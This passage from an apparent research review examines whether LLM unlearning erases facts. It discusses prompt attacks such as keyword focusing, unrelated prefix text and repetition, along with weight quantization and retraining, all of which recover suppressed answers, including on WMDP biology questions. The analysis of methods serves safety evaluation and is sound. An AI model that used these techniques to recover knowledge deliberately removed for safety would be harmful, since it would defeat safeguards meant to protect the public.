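Another way around the problem is to build the patch from authors other than the forgotten ones, so that it should not contain the forgotten facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) unlearned randomly chosen authors from the retain set in a separate copy of the model. It then computed a kind of average of the shift in each layer's hidden states between this copy and the model before unlearning, and used it as a correction, or steering vector, in the original unlearned model. Applied in the middle and later layers, the correction still recovered over half of the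 performance lost on the English forget set. It also worked in other languages, especially Chinese.

This is better evidence than Hong and colleagues' that facts survive unlearning. The strength of the correction was tuned to recover as much as possible, so the result is a worst case, but tuning the strength can't add a fact such as an author's birthplace to the model. The result also bears on the focus hypothesis. A correction derived from some authors worked for others, so much of the damage seems to be a general shift in the hidden states rather than a separate loss for each question's key words. Such a shift could still weaken attention to those words, among other effects.

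### Intact value vectors and missing facts

Restoring the value vectors recovered almost nothing, which shows that changes to these vectors in any one window were not enough to explain the change in output. Hong and colleagues infer from this that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place, but that inference needs more evidence.

The test could miss serious damage to a value vector, because the feed-forward output is a sum of products, $m_i v_i$. Suppose unlearning reduced a coefficient from 5 to 0.01 and also damaged its value vector. Restoring the vector alone would hardly change the output, because the model would still multiply it by 0.01.

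The opposite test is more informative. When Hong and colleagues restored the coefficients in the last layers, the model combined them with value vectors that had been through unlearning, and the output came close to the original, so those vectors must still work much as they did before. But this covers only the last few layers. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, the model collects information about the subject much earlier, so the high scores in the last layers can't show whether the early value vectors are intact.

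Whether unlearning removes a fact also depends on what counts as storing it. A value vector that makes "Apple" more likely can contribute to the answer to any question where the answer is Apple. The model produces "Apple" after "Beats Music" because the vector gets a large coefficient, which depends on the feed-forward key $k_i$ and the hidden state from earlier layers. If unlearning changed the keys so that "Beats Music" no longer triggered the right vectors, the value vectors would be intact and the coefficients wrong, which is what Hong and colleagues found. Yet the link between the company and its owner might no longer exist anywhere in the model.

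A wrong coefficient can therefore mean either that the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it, or that it has lost the connection that made it a fact about Beats Music. Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors as weights, but for the keys they copied only the coefficients that the keys produce. Restoring the keys as weights would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Editing the lookup or the extraction

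If some parts of a model look up a fact and others turn it into an answer, unlearning that changes only the second group should leave more of the fact recoverable than unlearning that changes the first. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mainly with a dataset that links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football.

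To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the feed-forward layers where accuracy rose steeply, roughly layers 2 to 8. They compared this choice with those of causal tracing and attribution patching, two standard techniques that rank parts of a model by their effect on the final output. These techniques tended to select later parts that extract the fact and format it as an answer. The researchers then trained only the chosen parts, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for each targeted choice.

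One experiment made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The models were tested first with the sentence used in training, which asks for the athlete's sport, and then with multiple-choice questions. The figures are the percentages of questions the model still answered correctly.

| Parts trained | Completing the sentence | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
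| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Randomly chosen parts | 95.2 | 82.2 |

The model with randomly chosen parts had hardly forgotten anything, so its score of 82.2 percent is roughly what a model that still knows the facts gets on the multiple-choice questions. The attribution-patching model never completed the sentence correctly but scored 76.7 percent here, so changing the form of the question brought back most of the answers. Guessing among the four choices would give 25 percent, so the models with edited lookup layers and the model trained as a whole showed no sign of remaining knowledge.

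The main difference is between editing the parts that shape the output and editing almost any set of parts that includes the lookup. Editing only the lookup layers gave a smaller advantage over training the whole model.

Guo and colleagues also tested recovery by further training. For this test, they replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes, and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the answers when causal tracing had chosen the parts to edit, and about 20 percent when the edits were in the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give a third, but the models scored lower because they had learned specific wrong answers and kept giving many of them. The 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the knowledge survived.

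Here too, some less targeted edits, including training the whole model and training random parts, did nearly as well as the lookup edits. On CounterFact, a broader collection of facts, the models relearned at most 7 percent regardless of the parts chosen, so that test could hardly distinguish the methods.

The classifier results were similar. After edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output, the classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early hidden states almost perfectly. They did so least often after lookup edits. A fact can thus remain in a model's early layers after the model stops outputting it. A new prompt can then retrieve the fact through parts of the model that the edit didn't change, as the multiple-choice questions apparently did without any instruction to focus on key words.

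Another result suggests that attention plays a role. Guo and colleagues used an optimiser to remove facts by setting about six million weights to zero, then counted where those weights were. When it could zero weights anywhere in the model, it zeroed 1.3 percent of those in the attention heads that extract facts, but only 0.1 percent of those in the lookup layers. But the lookup layers are much larger, so it still zeroed over three times as many weights there. The count also includes the weights that produce attention values, so it doesn't show that the heads stopped attending to the right words.

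### Key words and attention keys

The focus hypothesis assumes that a model needs the key words to find a memory. Dinh and colleagues tested this with novels such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*. For each of seven models, they collected 512-token passages that the model continued with the next 40 tokens of the book almost perfectly. They then interfered with the attention keys of up to twenty words per book and measured how much of the memorised text the model still produced.

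They made the word lists in three ways. The first used GPT-4o to list expressions specific to the book, such as "white rabbit" and "mock turtle". The second, their own method, picked the words that most strongly activated certain attention keys. The third ranked words by relevance to the output, and its list for *Alice* included "be", "an" and "had". For comparison, they also disturbed the same number of random words.

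In most models, disturbing the listed words reduced recall more than disturbing random ones. The difference was clearest in OLMo 2, where recall dropped sharply when the listed words were disturbed and hardly at all when random words were. But Dinh and colleagues disturbed all of OLMo 2's attention heads and only one to four heads in each of the other models, so the models aren't directly comparable. The two Llama 2 models were exceptions, which Dinh and colleagues attribute to the models' smaller vocabulary. This matters here because Llama-2-7B is one of the models in the keyword-attack study.

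The third list, which contains many common words, caused the largest drop in recall, so recall evidently depends on more than the distinctive words. Part of the drop probably reflects a general loss of fluency, because this list also damaged the text's quality the most.

The intervention is also less clean than it sounds. Dinh and colleagues set the keys of the chosen words to zero and describe this as stopping every other word from attending to them. But a zero key gives a score of 0, and softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight:

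$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{0}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_k$ are the scores of all the tokens. A word whose score used to be negative would even gain weight. The change removes the match between the query and the word, but not the word itself.

Even so, the experiment supports a modest version of the assumption. In several models, disrupting how attention matches distinctive words makes memorised text harder to retrieve. Zare Zade and colleagues got a compatible result by flattening attention everywhere. Neither experiment measured attention in models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO.

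### Attention weights before and after unlearning

Researchers have long disagreed about what attention weights explain, though they seem the natural thing to measure. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects from an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the weights together with the rest of the model. Finding other attention weights that give the same output doesn't show that the model's actual ones are irrelevant.

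For unlearning, the practical lesson is that a fall in attention to "Beats" would not by itself explain why a model stopped answering "Apple".

Like the deletion tests of Zhang and colleagues, Hong and colleagues' patches can't show whether the attention weights changed. If $\alpha_j$ and $v_j$ are the attention weight and attention value of token $j$ in the original model, and $\alpha'_j$ and $v'_j$ those in the unlearned one, the gap between the two attention outputs splits into two parts:

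$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j-\sum_j \alpha'_j v'_j=\sum_j(\alpha_j-\alpha'_j)\,v'_j+\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j-v'_j)$$

Attention output depends on the weights, which set how much the model attends to each word, and the values, which carry the information from each word. Suppose "Beats" has a weight of 0.5 and its value would add 4 points towards "Apple" at full weight, so it contributes 2. Halving either the weight or the value reduces that contribution to 1. Copying the whole attention output repairs both kinds of damage, so even the 0.3 to 0.4 that attention recovered doesn't show that the unlearned model was attending to the wrong words. Copying only the weights would isolate their effect.

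A model can forget with its attention weights almost unchanged. Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, worked with models that answer questions about images, and made them forget selected facts about a person, such as a date of birth, while keeping others, such as a hobby. For the facts to be forgotten, their method combines gradient ascent with a second term that pushes the attention values towards zero:

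$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{H}}\left\|V^{(\ell)}\right\|_2^2$$

Here $V^{(\ell)}$ holds the attention values in layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of layers involved. In tests on two models, with and without the image, Goh and colleagues' method left the lowest accuracy on forgotten facts of the methods compared, for both multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. They found only minor changes in the attention weights afterwards. Because their method acts on the values, this is little evidence of what gradient ascent would do by itself, but it shows that a model can forget facts without shifting its attention much.

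By contrast, attention changed a lot in an example from image generation. *SPARE* (2026) describes replacing a concept in Stable Diffusion by changing the layers that connect words of the prompt to regions of the picture. The words "gas pump" were linked to the pump before the change and to a garbage truck afterwards, and the difference was visible at the first step of generation. A large change in attention is to be expected here, since the method trained those layers.

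In language models, knowing which weights were trained doesn't show whether attention changed either. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry that used OLMo, training only the feed-forward layers had more effect on forgetting than training only the attention layers. So unlearning doesn't need to change the attention layers' parameters. But attention weights also depend on the hidden states, so a change in an early feed-forward layer can alter them in every later layer.

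Direct evidence is missing for the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. No published study appears to have compared attention weights in a text-only language model before and after ordinary unlearning, or to have raised the attention weights on the key words in an unlearned model to see whether the answer returns.

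## What else could explain the recovered answers?

Without a direct measurement of attention, the focus hypothesis depends heavily on the answers that FocusOnKey recovered. But the attack lengthens the prompt, repeats part of the question, tells the model to answer, and tries different subsets of the key tokens, which gives the model many chances to be right. Any one of these changes might recover some answers by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared the attack only with sampling, so their recovery rates don't show which of these changes mattered.

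### Repeating the question

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Who owns Beats Music?", the model processes "Beats" without access to "Music", so it can't yet tell that the word is part of a company's name. If the prompt contains the question twice, the second "Beats" can attend to the whole first copy. When a prompt of $n$ tokens is repeated, the token at position $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens the first time (counting itself) and $n+i$ the second time. The key words in FocusOnKey's extra sentence have the same advantage because they come after the complete question.

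*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none, at a fairly lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated words, not the extra length.

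The gains were largest where the order of the prompt mattered most. When the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage almost disappeared, with five wins for repetition, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because this reasoning often begins by restating the question. More copies can help further on some tasks. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that accuracy at labelling individual words rose with each added copy.

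*PARTREP* (2026) is even closer to the keyword attack. It scores the tokens of a prompt by how hard they are to predict and appends the highest-scoring ones after a phrase such as "Pay attention to these key tokens". This keeps the accuracy gains of repeating the whole prompt with less computation. Apart from how it picks the tokens, the method is FocusOnKey applied to models that haven't undergone unlearning. An unlearned model might therefore answer better after such a prompt even if unlearning hadn't changed its attention to the key words.

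The evidence is weaker for short factual questions like those in News and Books. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) included each question in the prompt one, three or five times and found no significant difference across five models (p = 0.70). In most of their settings, the prompt also included a passage with the answer. Their closed-book setting is more relevant because the model answered from memory and the prompt contained only the question.

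| Closed-book accuracy (%), asked once → five times | HotPotQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 → 30 | 31 → 33 | 38 → 41 |
| Phi-4 | 34 → 36 | 37 → 41 | 35 → 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 34 → 34 | 42 → 41 | 34 → 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 → 43 | 49 → 49 | 42 → 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 → 49 | 55 → 55 | 47 → 46 |

Llama-3.1-8B improved on all three datasets, and the Tsinghua team used the instruction-tuned version of that model. The significance test pooled every model and setting, so it could easily have missed a real gain in one small model. Still, the gain was modest. On HotPotQA, it equaled about 8 percent of the answers Llama had got wrong, while FocusOnKey recovered 31 to 54 percent of forgotten answers on average.

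That comparison may make repetition look weaker than it is, for two reasons. First, most of an ordinary model's mistakes concern facts it never knew, whereas the unlearned model could once give the forgotten answers. Second, accuracy reflects both the wrong answers that a new prompt corrects and the right ones it spoils, while a recovery rate covers only questions the unlearned model got wrong, so it can only go up. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and an extra sentence corrects 15 wrong answers and spoils 15 right ones, its accuracy stays at 50 percent but the recovery rate is 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their added sentence affected the questions the model still answered correctly after unlearning.

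### Adding unrelated text

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recovered answers without repeating any of the question. They put irrelevant text in front of the biology questions from WMDP. The English text began with a cat chasing a butterfly, the Latin was "Lorem ipsum", and the Hindi was a few paragraphs of placeholder text about its own use in page layouts.

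The most striking result came from Zephyr-7B after unlearning with a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The model got 66.5 percent of the questions right before unlearning and about 30 percent afterwards. With the Hindi text in front of the question, it got 57.3 percent right, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. With the English or Latin text, it got about 39 percent right.

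The table below gives results for more models. They come from a separate set of runs, in which Zephyr's Hindi figure was slightly lower. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is a method designed to make unlearning hard to undo. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model and method | Question alone | English text | Latin text | Hindi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 |
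| Mistral-7B, ELM | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.7 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 27.7 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 27.8 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 |

So a prompt can bring back much of the suppressed knowledge without containing any key words. Adding the Hindi text also let simple classifiers read the right answers from the ELM model's hidden states much better than before. In the RMU model, the classifiers found nothing useful with or without it.

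Not every change of wording recovers the answers. Jang and colleagues also rewrote the questions as poems and conversations, removed technical terms, and translated the questions into about ten languages. Most of these changes made little difference, even to ELM. Zephyr scored 28 percent on the Hindi questions, although a small model may simply be bad at biology in Hindi. Jang and colleagues suspect that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens disrupts the suppression, but they did not test this.

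Zhang and colleagues did not test ELM, but both studies tested RMU and gradient ascent with the ordinary loss on retained data, which Jang and colleagues call GradDiff. None of Jang and colleagues' prompts had much effect on either method, while FocusOnKey recovered 63.4 and 60.3 percent of the forgotten WMDP answers from them. This seems to favour the key words as the explanation, since repeating them apparently worked where other changes to the prompt failed.

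However, Jang and colleagues measured accuracy one prompt at a time. A model that mostly guesses will score about 30 percent with every prompt, but it may get different questions right each time. Someone who tries three prompts and counts a question as recovered if any answer is correct could reach $1-0.7^3$, or about 66 percent, if the guesses were independent. RMU's flat accuracy is therefore compatible with a high recovery rate, even if naming key words has no effect.

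Extra text can also help simply by getting a damaged model to answer in a usable form. When the RMU version of Zephyr received a plain WMDP question, only 37 percent of its responses were one of the letters A to D. With Latin text in front of the question, the share rose to 47 percent. FocusOnKey's added sentence mentions answering ("Focus on … to answer"), so it may have a similar effect on a model that would otherwise respond to a "who" question with a date. That would make a correct answer more likely, whichever words the sentence names.

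### Supplying the start of the answer

Unlearning might leave a fact in place but stop the model from starting the sentence that contains it. If an answer consists of a standard opening followed by a name, its log-probability is a sum of two terms:

$$\log p(\text{answer}\mid x)=\log p(\text{opening}\mid x)+\log p(\text{name}\mid x,\text{opening})$$

Gradient ascent can lower the sum almost entirely by lowering the first term. Suppose the opening's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001 while the name's probability after that opening stays at 0.9. The model will then almost never produce the full answer, but it will still usually complete the sentence correctly if the prompt supplies the opening.

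Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat after it had unlearned ten of TOFU's fictional authors. One question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer repeats the place and date before giving the name. As unlearning went on, the loss rose more on these opening words than on the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening up to "is", the model produced the right name about 90 percent of the time. (They call the opening the template and the name the keyword. Their "keyword" is thus the answer itself and not a word of the question, so their finding that keywords survive unlearning says nothing about focus on key tokens.)

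With ten authors, 90 percent means about nine names, but the result is convincing because a model could hardly guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The name must still have been in the model. It is less clear why the model produced it, because the supplied opening also repeats "Kuwait City" and the date of birth, the most informative words of the question. This makes the experiment partly a keyword attack too. A bare opening such as "The author's full name is" would have separated the effect of supplying an opening from the effect of repeating key words.

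Yoon and colleagues traced the problem to the uniform phrasing of the forget set, which repeats the same kind of question and answer for every author. They had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways and ran unlearning on the rephrased versions instead. After this change, supplying the opening recovered 30 percent of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at the later checkpoints.

This makes the explanation less plausible for the Tsinghua results on News and Books, where the methods unlearned running text. Such text has no standard answer for training to suppress. A looser version of the explanation could still apply if unlearning has made the first token of the right answer unlikely, as in Reisizadeh and colleagues' example. An added sentence might then lead the model to begin its answer differently and still state the fact. Zhang and colleagues print too few recovered answers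 to check whether this happened.

### Many tries

A list of six words has $2^6-1=63$ non-empty subsets. Suppose the prompt built from each subset has a 2 percent chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others. By the same formula as for repeated sampling, at least one succeeds with probability $1-0.98^{63}$, or about 72 percent. So trying all 63 prompts can recover most answers even if each prompt almost always fails. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the independence is unrealistic because prompts that differ by a word or two will often produce the same wrong answer. The chances also differ between questions. If one question in ten had a 20 percent chance per prompt and the others had none, the average would still be 2 percent, but 63 prompts would recover only about 10 percent of the answers.

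Luck can explain more when the answer is easy to guess. A model that knows nothing about the coronation photographs is unlikely to name Hugo Burnand in 63 attempts, or even in 6,000. A percentage or a country is easier to guess. Luck is most plausible on WMDP, if the prompts listed the four options. They presumably did, but Zhang and colleagues also describe the evaluation as using question-answer pairs and leave the exact prompt unclear.

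If the prompts did list the options, one random guess per question would recover 25 percent of the forgotten answers, two independent guesses 44 percent and three 58 percent. FocusOnKey averaged 54.4 percent on WMDP, which a model with no knowledge could match with fewer than three independent guesses per question on average.

The sampling results suggest that the guesses were not independent. If sampling used five draws, as in the 2026 study, random choices among four options would have recovered 76 percent of the answers, but the average was 31.3 percent. The unlearned models evidently chose the same wrong options repeatedly. They might have done so across different keyword prompts too, although new wording probably changes a model's choice more often than another random draw does. Guessing could therefore explain anywhere from a modest share to nearly all of the WMDP recoveries, but it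 is a poor explanation for most of the News recoveries.

A longer search also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. If GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 percent of wrong answers at random, 63 wrong answers to the same question would produce at least one false recovery 47 percent of the time. Neither Tsinghua study measured the judge's error rate, though Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such judges have known failure modes and may disagree with human graders. A test of further training by Yoon and colleagues gives some idea of how large the problem could be. GPT-4o marked 100 percent of the outputs as correct, but only 70 percent contained the exact full name. Some of the others may still have been correct, for example if they used a variant spelling of the name.

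### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment needs an unlearned model, a retrained model and a set of questions that the original model answered correctly but both of these get wrong. The experimenter would give both models the same four kinds of prompt:

- the question, followed by FocusOnKey's instruction with key tokens
- the question, followed by the same instruction with as many other words from the question, chosen at random
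- the question, followed by neutral text of the same length
- the question twice

Each kind of prompt would get the same number of tries, say ten, with the wording fixed in advance. For the repeated question, the variants could differ in a linking phrase such as "Let me repeat that". Decoding would be greedy throughout, and the judge would not know which prompt had produced an answer. A fifth kind of prompt, which supplies a neutral opening for the answer such as "The answer is", would test whether unlearning suppresses the start of the answer.

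| Explanation | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost focus on key words | Key tokens recover far more than random words or neutral text | Almost no recovery |
| Repetition helps any model | Repeating the whole question works about as well as key tokens; neutral text does not help | Few recoveries, mostly on questions it can partly work out |
| Any change of wording helps | All four prompts recover similar numbers of answers | Almost no recovery |
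| Unlearning suppresses the opening | The neutral opening recovers the most | Almost no recovery |
| Lucky guesses | All prompts do about equally well, and more tries recover more | The same rates as in the unlearned model |

If the recovered answers are guesses, the unlearned model has no more of the information than the retrained one. The other explanations differ on why a prompt works, but in all of them the model still has the information. More than one of them may be true, in which case the differences between the prompts' results would show roughly how much each contributes.

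Lost focus and ordinary repetition would be the hardest to tell apart, because repeating the whole question also repeats its key words. An experimenter could separate them by running the same prompts on questions outside the forget set that the model gets wrong. For a fair comparison, the model should give the right answers to these questions about as much probability as it gives the forgotten answers. If naming the key words corrected both kinds of error equally often, there would be no reason to think it repairs damage from unlearning.

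The experimenter should also include questions that the unlearned model still answers correctly, to count how many of those answers each prompt makes wrong. Results for RMU should be analyzed separately. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* suggests that words from the forget set disrupt models unlearned with RMU. If so, repeating those words could do more harm than adding neutral text, which would fit the low recovery rates for RMU on News and Books.

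The 2025 results seem to rest on 20 to 50 forgotten questions per method, which would be too few to distinguish a recovery rate of 50 percent from one of 35 percent. By the usual statistical standards, that takes roughly 170 questions per prompt, or fewer if every prompt uses the same questions. TOFU has a large enough forget set, allows a true retrained model for comparison, and uses invented names that nobody could guess. Its repetitive phrasing would be a problem, so the forget set should first go through the kind of rewording that Yoon and colleagues used.

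## How much does a prompt attack tell us about whether information was erased?

A successful attack is much better evidence than a failed one. If a prompt brings back an answer that a retrained model wouldn't give to the same prompt, the unlearned model must still hold the information, however many other prompts fail. A failed prompt shows only that this particular wording didn't work. For example, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that RMU withstood many automated attacks but not attacks that people wrote by hand.

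### What one attack does to the odds

Suppose an attack recovers half of the facts that a model still holds. It will also get some erased facts right, because the model guesses well or the judge is lenient. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds that the model still holds a fact:

$$\frac{P(\text{held}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{erased}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{held})}{P(\text{erased})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{held})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{erased})}$$

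If a prompt attack recovers retained information 50 percent of the time and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a success multiplies the odds that the information was retained by 0.5/0.05, or 10. With a false-positive rate of 30 percent, a success multiplies those odds by less than 2.

| False-positive rate | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | Probability after success, starting from 50% | Probability after failure, starting from 50% |
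|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 91% | 34% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.71 | 63% | 42% |

A false-positive rate of 30 percent is realistic for WMDP, where a single random guess is right 25 percent of the time. The rate should be close to zero when the answer is a photographer's name. Running the same attack on a model retrained without the target information would measure the false-positive rate, but the keyword studies lack this control.

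Attacks tend to fail on the same models, so several failures are weaker evidence of erasure than they would be if the attacks were independent. At the 5 percent rate, five independent failures would multiply the odds by 0.04. In the 2026 benchmark, however, sampling and FocusOnKey mostly had high or low recovery rates together, so once one has failed, the other's failure adds little evidence.

The same asymmetry applies to a whole set of questions. Let $h$ be the share of forgotten answers that the model still holds, $s$ the attack's success rate on those answers, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The recovery rate is then

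$$r=hs+(1-h)f$$

Someone who knows $f$ but not $s$ can calculate only a minimum for $h$, by assuming that the attack never misses a fact the model holds ($s=1$):

$$h\ \ge\ \frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

FocusOnKey's average recovery rate on News was 51 percent. If its false-positive rate was 5 percent, the models still held at least 48 percent of the forgotten answers. If the false-positive rate was 30 percent, they held at least 30 percent. For RMU, with a recovery rate of 9.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the minimum is about 5 percent. These rates don't give a useful maximum, because the RMU model might hold only about 5 percent of the forgotten answers, with the attack recovering every one, or it might hold all of them, with the attack recovering about 10 percent.

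Ren and colleagues describe soft-token attacks, which adjust the model's input vectors, rather than adding words to the prompt, until the model produces a chosen answer. These attacks can make a model output text that was never in its training data, so their success is not evidence of what information the model has stored.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built models that held the facts but lowered the scores of the right answers by 10 logits. That divides the odds of an affected token by about 22,000, so even thousands of random draws would rarely produce it. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the altered model passed every test that only runs the model without changing it. More generally, for any finite list of prompts, a model can fail to produce a fact on all of them and still produce it on another prompt.

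### Tests that need more access

Besides writing prompts, testers who have a model's weights can store them at lower precision, train the model further, or compare its hidden states with those of other models.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it detects | How success can mislead | How failure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | The model's answers; for FocusOnKey, also the original model | Answers that other wording can reach | Lucky guesses over many tries | Another prompt might work |
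| Quantization | The weights | Suppression by small weight changes | A retrained model may score as high | Larger changes can suppress a fact too |
| Training on related text | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Associations that survive in the weights | The text may teach part of the answer | The fact may have no strong link to the text |
| Training on other forgotten facts | As above, plus part of the forget set | A common mechanism that hides many facts | One fact may help in guessing another | The model may hide each fact separately |
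| Unlearning Depth Score | The weights of the unlearned and original models, and ideally a retrained one | Traces of the answer in hidden states | Retrained models differ among themselves | The question may no longer call up the fact |

### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by rounding every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$. With $N$ bits per weight,

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

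For example, if the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 with 4 bits, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether rounding undoes unlearning in practice, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. (They are not the team that developed FocusOnKey.) They asked the MUSE questions before and after rounding to 4 bits, with the retrained model as a control. The figures are word-overlap scores on forget-set questions.

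| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary loss | 28.9 | 50.1 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 27.1 | 50.9 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 46.1 | 51.4 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO + KL | 36.6 | 53.7 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

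On Books, all four unlearned models scored below the retrained model at full precision and above it after rounding to 4 bits. Because rounding also lowers the original model's score, the fairest comparison is among the 4-bit models. In that comparison, the unlearned models' scores were 77 to 96 percent of the way from the retrained model's score to the original's on News, and 61 to 83 percent on Books. The team's headline figures are that models retained 21 percent of the knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83 percent after. Judging by the team's worked example, these figures don't subtract what a retrained model would score. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* confirmed this in 2026.

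Recovering knowledge by rounding the weights is stronger evidence of suppression than recovering it with the keyword attack. Rounding adds no information to the model, the questions stay the same, and the retrained model's score indicates how much of the result needs no knowledge of the forget set. The recovery also has an explanation that doesn't involve attention. The unlearning methods used low learning rates and a retain term to avoid damaging the model, so they moved most weights only slightly, and rounding can undo such small changes.

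*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (December 2026) traces part of this fragility to the training code. It examined seven public unlearning repositories, including the one Zhang, Wang and colleagues used. That code stored the weights during training in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A training step of 0.00001, the size expected at the learning rates used on MUSE, is less than half that distance, so the weight rounds back to its previous value, and the same happens at the next step. Training this way froze 83 to 95 percent of the weights it was supposed to change. The updates that did get through were concentrated in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them.

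The result shows that the rounded models still held the information. It is weaker evidence that gradient ascent or NPO can't remove a fact, because the code may have prevented most of the intended changes.

Unlearning with newer methods often survives rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit scores of 28.8 on News and 25.5 on Books for its method, compared with 35.4 and 24.4 for a retrained model rounded the same way. *KUDA* also reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026), which found recovery above 80 percent in some settings with standard methods, adds a loss that pushes the changes past the rounding boundaries. That should make a model pass the quantization test, but the larger changes could suppress the fact more firmly instead of removing it.

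### Training the model again

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten answers but didn't contain them. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors. They then trained it on question-answer pairs from the forget set that left out one book by each author, and tested whether it could name the missing books. After light unlearning, it named them more than 70 percent of the time. One of the titles was "Le Petit Sultan", which a model would be unlikely to guess. The titles were harder to recover after more thorough unlearning.

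They also unlearned the WMDP material and then trained the models on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles. For Zephyr-7B unlearned with gradient ascent, a language model's rating of its answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10, close to the rating before unlearning. This result is less convincing than the one with book titles, because the rating measured answer quality and at least some of the unlearned model's output was garbled. Further training on ordinary prose could have raised the score just by making the model fluent again.

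In a simpler experiment, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, and then unlearn them. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back in 100 percent of the tests if the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, but never if the pair had appeared only once, however long they trained. A fact that the model saw only once could therefore survive unlearning and still not turn up in this kind of test.

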